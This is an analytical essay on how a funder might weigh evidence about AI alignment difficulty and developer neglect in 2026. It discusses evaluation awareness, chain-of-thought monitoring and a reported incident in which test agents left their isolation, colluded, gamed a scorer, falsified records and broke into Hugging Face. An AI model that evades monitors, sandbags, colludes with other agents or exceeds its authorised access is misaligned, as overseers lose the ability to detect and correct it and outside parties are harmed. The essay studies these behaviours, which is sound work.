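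Fast progress is weak evidence that AI will be hard to make safe. It leaves less time for safety research, but models could improve just as quickly if they were easy to keep safe. People also draw different conclusions from the same measurements, so better measurements alone may not produce agreement about the danger. METR (2025) surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters about several hypothetical results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research, because it had found so much disagreement over what such results imply.

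### Tests that models recognise

The sceptical forecasters were waiting for demonstrations, which developers can look for by testing each model before release. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that such testing has become harder to do reliably, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore release a model without noticing its dangerous abilities. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, helped to guide the report, so it reflects more than the views of a few pessimists.

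Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) confirm in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. They built a tool that measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily models recognise a particular test. The second measurement may be more useful for weighing test results, because a pass deserves more trust on a test that few models recognise than on one that nearly all recognise.

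Capable models will probably learn to recognise when they are being tested, whether the safety problem is hard or easy. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Even a well-behaved model might notice a test and act exactly as it would anywhere else, so evaluation awareness alone is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. It matters because it weakens the evidence from other tests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model fails a test 60% of the time if the problem is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. A pass then lowers the funder's probability of a hard problem from 40% to 23%. Now suppose that, if the problem is hard, the model recognises half of the tests and always passes those, so it fails only 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability only to 34%. A failure is still evidence of a hard problem, but its likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 3.

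### Reasoning that people can read

Evaluation awareness would matter less if developers could see why a model behaved well. Today's leading models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers use other models to scan it for signs of bad intentions. If a model passes a test because it recognised that it was being tested, the chain of thought may show this.

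OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

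OpenAI stresses that most of the evasion happened because testers had told Astra to evade, so the results mostly show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside innocent text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These findings are reassuring about Astra's present conduct, but it is now less certain that the monitors would notice if it behaved badly.

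The two findings are difficult to interpret together, because a model would receive fewer flags if it behaved better or if its reasoning became less revealing. OpenAI's monitors also check the model's actions, which are harder to disguise than its reasoning, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

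Readable reasoning may also become rarer. Fortune (2026) interviewed safety experts about Astra's use of *looped Transformers*. This design runs information repeatedly through the same layers of the network, which lets a model do more of its work without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

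If the experts are right, the funder can't assume that evidence will improve as models become more capable. Waiting a year might bring more observations, but each might be less informative.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The tests used large numbers of *agents*, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

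Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

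OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents began attacking Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which the security team repaired before letting the tests resume. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to the discovery of what the agents had done.

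A warning about six weeks before the break-in did not reach the people who needed it. When OpenAI examined its records afterwards, it found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on the tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the same monitors might do less well on a new kind of failure.

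For the funder, the incident is mixed evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe. Some details are what one would expect if it were hard. The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. In the main phase, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined. Some also risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which is hard to explain as eagerness to finish an assignment.

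Other details suggest a problem that engineers can manage. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Giving agents a safe way to abandon an impossible task might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the full investigation, says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

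The investigation mainly covered the week from 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the warnings in May and June. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. They found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. These trials were easy to see and apparently meant to fool the scorer, but they show that the record of an incident may be incomplete.

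Suppose the funder thinks that an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if the problem is hard and 40% if it is easy. The probability of a hard problem then rises from 40% to 50%, and that of the worst future from 20% to 25%, which is enough to favour the package. Another funder might think that failures tend to stay hidden in harder futures, so a visible incident was less likely if the problem is hard, say 45% compared with 60% if it is easy. For that funder, the same incident would lower the probability of the worst future to about 17%. The published facts fit both views. All these figures are invented, and they leave aside what the incident shows about how careful OpenAI is.

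### Whether today's misbehaviour is adversarial

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a reason to think dangerous AI systems would give themselves away. He accepts that current models are sometimes dishonest, disobey instructions and cheat, but he argues that these failures are related to the task they have been given. A model may follow the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose, or break an obvious rule in order to succeed. It does not generally pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated aim of its own. Barak calls this pattern *bounded misalignment*.

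If Barak is right, one model can monitor another effectively. Two models with different instructions would have no shared agenda and so no reason to cover for each other, and a developer could catch more failures by adding monitors. The monitor could even be the stronger model. Barak therefore expects warning signs before a catastrophe in which AI systems deceive their developers for years. He points out that models can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model recently disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. If scheming appeared as soon as a model could plan that far ahead, developers should perhaps have seen it by now.

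Some people reply that models may already be scheming but are too good at it for anyone to notice. In response, Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training, because a model that begins to scheme will probably be bad at it at first. This is persuasive if the tendency to scheme develops gradually, alongside the skill. But if a model became skilled at deception for other reasons and acquired a motive to deceive only later, there might be no early period when its scheming was easy to detect.

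The Hugging Face incident supports Barak on some points. The agents' aim grew out of the test, they wrote down much of what they were doing, and monitors that OpenAI ran afterwards detected the behaviour. But agents with different tasks did cooperate, and OpenAI reports that some began to pursue access and information for the group instead of solving their own tasks. They also adopted goals from one another without much suspicion. This makes it less safe to assume that different instructions are enough to stop models from cooperating. It doesn't prove that a monitor would join a conspiracy, since the agents had similar problems and something to gain from working together.

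Barak also thinks that misalignment can do great harm without any scheming, especially when AI systems help to build their successors. Each generation might then be slightly better or slightly worse aligned than the last. He is optimistic that developers can get the improvement they need through investment and careful work, without new discoveries. This gives the funder a reason to worry about neglect, because a developer that did not make the effort would not get the improvement.

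### Learning from repeated failure

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way of developing AI that would also produce evidence about how difficult alignment is. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and then audit it with many largely independent methods, such as inspecting its internal computations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, they change their plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable.

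Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, a model Anthropic released in 2025, showed that it was cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected this by adjusting the training. This is a modest example of developers finding, understanding and reducing a fault, which one would expect to see more often if the problem is manageable.

How much repeated failure reveals depends on the audits. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the audits never stop a well-aligned model.

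| | Easy problem | Hard problem, good audits | Hard problem, poor audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Misaligned models that the audits catch | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Training attempts that the audits stop | 9% | 81% | 9% |
| Models passing the audits that are still misaligned | 1% | 47% | 89% |

With good audits, a developer's first attempt is nine times as likely to fail if the problem is hard as if it is easy. One failure would raise the funder's probability that the problem is hard from 40% to 86%. With poor audits, the developer stops 9% of attempts whether the problem is hard or easy, so the result is no evidence of difficulty. A developer in the last column would see the same results as one in the first, although 89% of the models it approved would be misaligned.

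Further failures may add little evidence, because the same batch of bad training data might have spoiled several attempts in a row. Under the proposal, developers would therefore look for the cause after each failure. The failure is weak evidence about how hard alignment is in general if removing the suspected cause fixes the problem, but much stronger evidence if the problem returns after several well-founded repairs.

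Audits can also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep changing a model until it passes may be selecting for misaligned models that the audits can't detect. Anthropic suggests that a set of excellent and varied audits might remain reliable through thousands of rounds, whereas two or three audits might fail after a handful. It therefore wants colleagues to test the audits on deliberately misaligned models. Even if the audits detect all of these, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a real misaligned model might differ from any that the colleagues thought of.

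Anthropic expects the method to become less reliable once systems reason much better than people, since they may find ways past the audits that no human tester would. The proposal is mainly for problems of intermediate difficulty, but Anthropic thinks it could still provide evidence of danger in harder cases. A neglectful developer might never run such audits, so the funder would have to learn how difficult the problem is from more careful companies. This is one reason Anthropic's recommendation to publish the lessons of each failure matters to people outside the company.

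### Acting on incomplete evidence

Governments face much the same choice as the funder. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared for serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which of these risks governments should accept.

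The funder in the example could easily overlook the danger of acting too early. A team that starts writing software now has to design it for systems that will exist in two years. Suppose the design is outdated by then and removes only 10 units of harm in the worst future instead of 20. The probability of the worst future above which the package is better than the broad measure then rises from 22.7% to about 42%. If half of the hard futures contain a neglectful developer, the funder would need to be 83% sure that the problem is hard. Starting from 40%, that would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.5, and no result from the tests, the monitors or the Hugging Face incident has an agreed ratio anywhere near that.

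If the software would still work well in two years, much weaker evidence is enough, and a funder close to the threshold might reasonably act on the incident alone. Asking the engineers how soon their design would become obsolete could therefore be more useful than another study of whether models are scheming.

Waiting for a clearer technical sign suits some decisions better than others. The warnings came about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, which was ample time to stop a test but far too little to write the package. A company can reasonably decide each week whether to continue a training run based on what its monitors find. The funder needs a much earlier sign, such as how a company treats safety, which may be visible long before its systems are dangerous.

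## Can developers who neglect safety be identified in advance?

Evidence about developers could settle the funder's choice even if the technical evidence stays unclear. The funder expects neglect in half of the hard futures, and the monitoring package becomes the better choice once that share reaches about 57%. An observation would raise it that far if it were slightly more than 1.3 times as likely from a developer that will neglect safety as from one that won't. If neglect were certain, the worst future would have the same 40% probability as a hard problem, well above the break-even probability for that future.

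AI companies talk about safety constantly, but they could say most of it whether or not they took safety seriously. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, examined reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and concluded that such commitments were an unreliable guide to what the companies do.

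### What a careless company would find expensive

The penalty for breaking a safety promise has to be large enough to deter a neglectful company from making it. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 3 units to any company. A careful company expects to break the promise 5% of the time, through mistakes or bad luck, and a neglectful one expects to break it half the time. If breaking it costs 4 units in fines and lost customers, the neglectful company expects to lose only 2, so both companies promise. If breaking it costs 10, the neglectful company expects to lose 5 and doesn't promise, while the careful one expects to lose half a unit and does. Any penalty between 6 and 60 units separates the two, but above 60 the careful company wouldn't promise either.

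*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines a *costly signal* as a statement or action from which the sender cannot back down without political, reputational or financial harm. It distinguishes four kinds. *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, for example to test one's models. *Sunk costs* are incurred at the start, as with large testing facilities. *Installment costs* are incurred later, as with continued verification of AI systems. *Reducible costs* are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

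Safety investments differ in how well they would expose a neglectful developer. A rich but careless company can afford a testing facility as easily as a careful one, so sunk costs mostly distinguish rich companies from poor ones. Continued verification is cheap to begin and easy to abandon, so the third year is more informative than the first. Interpretable models may be the most useful, because a company recovers the money it spends on them only if it uses them to find faults.

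Holding back a finished product is expensive for any company, especially one that cares mainly about sales. CSET's business example was Anthropic delaying its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale in April 2026. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at cyberattacks for a broad release and gave access only to selected partners, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland.

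Outsiders can misread such restraint if they don't know who decided on it. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, but reportedly because the US government asked it to, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A developer that neglects safety would probably have complied with that request too.

### Neglect as a response to rivals

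How careful a company is may depend more on its position than on its character. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI in which all the teams have the same preferences and none is careless by nature.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

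Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, because the outcome is good with probability *s* and the team then prefers its own success by *e*. The cut therefore gains the team ε*se*/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

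*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if this is above 1

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at full safety, so weaker teams compensate by taking less care. If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead, Δ. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake.

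The table applies these formulas with μ = 2, so capability can add at most 2 points to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

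In this model, disaster generally becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, or more knowledge of their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of knowledge surprising. But if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the strongest of five is seldom weak. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

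The formula for the leader's safety suggests that a company's past conduct is a poor guide to what it will do under closer competition. At an enmity of 1, a company with a lead of 1 takes every precaution, so someone who watched it for years at that distance would have recorded perfect conduct. If a rival then cuts the lead to 0.2, the same company, with its staff and values unchanged, runs an 80% risk of disaster.

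Good behaviour in calm times is therefore weak evidence. Suppose 90% of the companies that will stay careful under pressure behave well today, and so do 70% of those that will neglect safety. A funder who sees a company behave well would then lower the estimated probability of neglect in a hard future from 50% to 44%, and the probability of the worst future from 20% to 17.5%.

The state of the race might be more informative than any one company's record. In November 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with such a thin lead takes little care unless enmity between the competitors is low. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

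The model leaves out customers, regulators and the chance to learn from small failures, all of which might keep a company careful in a close race. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting safety. A real company could underestimate the danger and take even less care than the model predicts.

### Promises that companies dropped

OpenAI promised in July 2023 that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI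 had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised fifth.

This evidence suggests that OpenAI neglected safety. OpenAI risked little by making the promise, because it had published no schedule that outsiders could check, whereas the people who resigned gave up their jobs and had seen the company from the inside. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though he expected to lose his shares. But Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, six months earlier, so he might have left anyway.

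OpenAI's disbanded team resembles the funder's hypothetical signal, which was six times as likely in the worst future. Two years later, however, OpenAI had the second-highest grade of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, which suggests caution about that figure. One company can't show how often a disbanded team precedes neglect, but this case shows that the sign can be hard to reconcile with the later record.

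In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if its models' safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly when capabilities are public, taking care in proportion to its lead.

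The reviewers for the index want Anthropic to reverse the change, but the change has some merit. A company that doesn't expect to keep a promise is more honest if it withdraws it beforehand, and a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The episode also shows why the pledge was weak evidence. Anthropic could rewrite it and face only some criticism, and in the earlier figures a penalty that small doesn't separate careful companies from neglectful ones.

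The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, so Anthropic's decision to drop one is weak evidence of how it differs from its rivals. But the funder wants to compare possible futures, not companies. Four leading developers are more likely to back away from their pledges at about the same time in a future where competition outweighs caution, so the funder should raise its probability of neglect a little.

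Leaders of several companies have since said they would support a pause under certain conditions. When the institute reviewed these statements in July, all of them required many companies in several countries to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Such a promise commits a company to nothing until everyone else has agreed. It may still be sincere, because in the race model even a team that fears disaster would be reluctant to slow down alone.

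The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all promised to adopt internal controls and use outside auditors, but there is no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Two months earlier, the reviewers had given Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F. Since both signed, a signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the funder has to wait to see how each company acts on it.

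Personnel disputes are harder to judge. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claims that OpenAI had used a pretext to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and that their former colleagues were now afraid. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

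Outsiders can't check either account. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the affair to cut its ties with METR. That has not happened so far, and six weeks later OpenAI named METR as one of its outside assessors. But if OpenAI employees have become more reluctant to talk, the funder will hear fewer warnings from them and could wrongly conclude that there is less to worry about.

### Pauses and the failures behind them

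AI companies stopped work for safety reasons several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In late September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

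A pause requires both a failure serious enough to justify one and a developer willing to stop. Careful developers have fewer failures but stop more readily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 20% chance of a serious failure in a given year and pauses after 90% of them, while a neglectful one has a 60% chance and pauses after 30%. Both then have an 18% chance of a failure followed by a pause, so knowing only that a developer paused doesn't help establish how careful it is. A serious failure without a pause would be much stronger evidence of neglect, since it happens to 42% of neglectful developers in a given year and 2% of careful ones.

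Whether a pause after a failure is evidence of care depends largely on whether the company could have kept the failure quiet. If everyone knows about the failure, pressure from customers and politicians might make even a neglectful developer pause 80% of the time. A failure followed by a pause then happens to 48% of neglectful developers and still 18% of careful ones, so it raises the probability of neglect from 50% to 73% and the probability of the worst future to 29%. If nobody outside would have known, the neglectful developer might pause only 10% of the time. A failure followed by a pause then lowers the probability of neglect from 50% to 25% and the probability of the worst future to 10%.

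OpenAI's August pause is closer to the first case, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and the press was following the story. A neglectful company might have paused too. Anthropic's pause is similar, although Anthropic disclosed the break-ins itself. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a planned release over it, when it could have released the model and hoped nobody would notice.

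On the other hand, OpenAI had already paused for repairs in August, and its next model still exceeded its limits. This could mean that the repairs were poor or that the problem is hard. If the problem is hard, the worst future would be more likely through the other dimension. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Astra had the lowest rate of cheating to get a good score, at 0.8%, in a comparison of many companies' models published in December by the safety start-up Gray Swan. That suggests OpenAI made some use of the time, though cheating on a test is a different fault from exceeding one's authority, and the comparison measures a product rather than its developer's conduct.

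### Grading the companies

A systematic comparison of companies might be more reliable than single events, which are easy to over-interpret. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It drew on public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company against a fixed standard, not against the other companies. They graded only the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

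| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
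| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

The "existential safety" column is the most relevant to the worst future, because it covers companies' plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D+. If these grades measure care, several neglectful developers already exist, and the funder needs to know whether one of them will build dangerous systems. Three of the companies with the lowest grades do not seem close to doing so, but xAI has the resources to compete.

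The institute acknowledges the grades' main weakness, which is that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't always distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, so part of the drop may reflect the missing answers. The Chinese companies' low grades partly reflect a system in which firms leave safety policy to the government.

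Others object to the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to inspect and adapt. Both complaints have some merit. They cast more doubt on how low the grades are than on how the companies rank, although Mistral's last place could partly reflect its business model.

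An earlier study by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public disclosures to score 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, though a company may have good reasons not to publish the details of its security.

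Events in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of what such scores predict. The institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. The unauthorised messages that preceded the Hugging Face break-in had been going on for three weeks by then, though the reviewers could not have known. They had graded the breadth of OpenAI's tests, but the failure was in how OpenAI ran them.

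The grades would also be hard to interpret even with better data. The three companies with the highest grades have some of the most capable models. They may be careful because of their values, or because companies near the front are under less pressure to neglect safety, as in the version of the race model where weaker teams take fewer precautions. If the second explanation is right, a company that lost its lead could also lose its high grade.

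### Outside evaluators and compulsory audits

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see much that the index's reviewers can't.

Anthropic began its arrangement with METR in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may object to redactions in public. A company with something to hide would find it risky to offer the same terms.

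The first results show how much a developer can withhold through redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The race model gives some support to that reason, because teams in it usually take less care when they know each other's capabilities. But a company that wanted to hide its neglect could give the same reason, and readers would have to rely on METR to tell them which reason was the real one. It helps that METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

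OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo may tell the public what limits it worked under.

Critics consider this much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet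 for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

These restrictions matter more to the funder than to someone studying the models. Access to models and training data helps evaluators assess how well a system behaves. But neglect is more likely to appear in what managers tell their staff to skip, which evaluators would learn about from conversations and internal messages.

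The size of an evaluation team also limits what it can find. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Suppose the evaluators can examine a quarter of a company's work, and any signs of neglect would be found in only one part of it. A neglectful company then has a 75% chance of a clean report. If the probability of neglect was 50% beforehand, a clean report lowers it only to 43%.

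Voluntary programmes also let the least careful company stay out, and Reuters notes that companies choose their own evaluators. Compulsory audits would reach developers that would never volunteer, and Illinois will require such audits from 2028 under SB 315. How much they reveal will depend on the standard auditors apply. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety policy, a company with a vague policy will pass easily. The reviewers for the index found that several policies lacked measurable thresholds.

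Other sources of information may arrive sooner. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told one of its members to set up an incident-reporting system, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that both parties might support mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections by veto-proof margins. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents and a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, but a court can order a company to produce documents that it would not show an evaluator.

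None of this helps much with a decision that is due now. If the funder's team starts at the end of 2026, it will finish the software at the end of 2028, when the first compulsory audits in Illinois may have only just appeared. The funder could still use early audits and incident reports to decide whether to pay for the second year of work and which companies to approach with the finished software.

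## Weighing the worst future by its probability

After considering the evidence about AI systems and their developers, the funder may still think the worst future is about 20% likely. That estimate matters a great deal for some of the funder's decisions but makes no difference to others.

### Whether to fund and which to fund

Suppose a second team offers the funder an alarm for the data centres that rent computers to AI companies. It is another worst-case-only measure and costs as much as the monitoring package, so it also wastes 2 units in the better future. It works without the developer's help but is less sensitive, so it removes 12 units of harm in the worst future instead of 20. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gains are:

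- Monitoring package: 20*p* − 2(1 − *p*)
- Data-centre alarm: 12*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

The costs are the same, so the package is ahead by 8*p* units, which is 0.08 units if *p* is 1% and 4 units if *p* is 50%. The package is better at any probability above zero, so people who disagree about how likely the worst future is should still agree on which measure to prefer.

They may disagree about whether to buy either. The alarm is better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 14%, and better than the broad measure only if *p* is above 36%. For the package, those thresholds are 9.1% and 22.7%. If *p* is 20%, the funder should buy the broad measure, even though the package is clearly the better of the two worst-case-only measures.

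The probability cancels only if both options waste the same amount in the better future. If the alarm wasted 0.5 units there instead of 2, the package would be better only when 8*p* exceeded 1.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* was above about 16%.

The two measures must also help in the same bad futures. Suppose the package removes 20 units only if someone inside the company installs it, while the alarm always removes 12. Then the package is better only if such a person exists in more than 60% of worst futures. The funder must therefore estimate how likely the worst future is to include such a person, but still doesn't need to know how likely that future is.

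### Voting as if one vote decided the election

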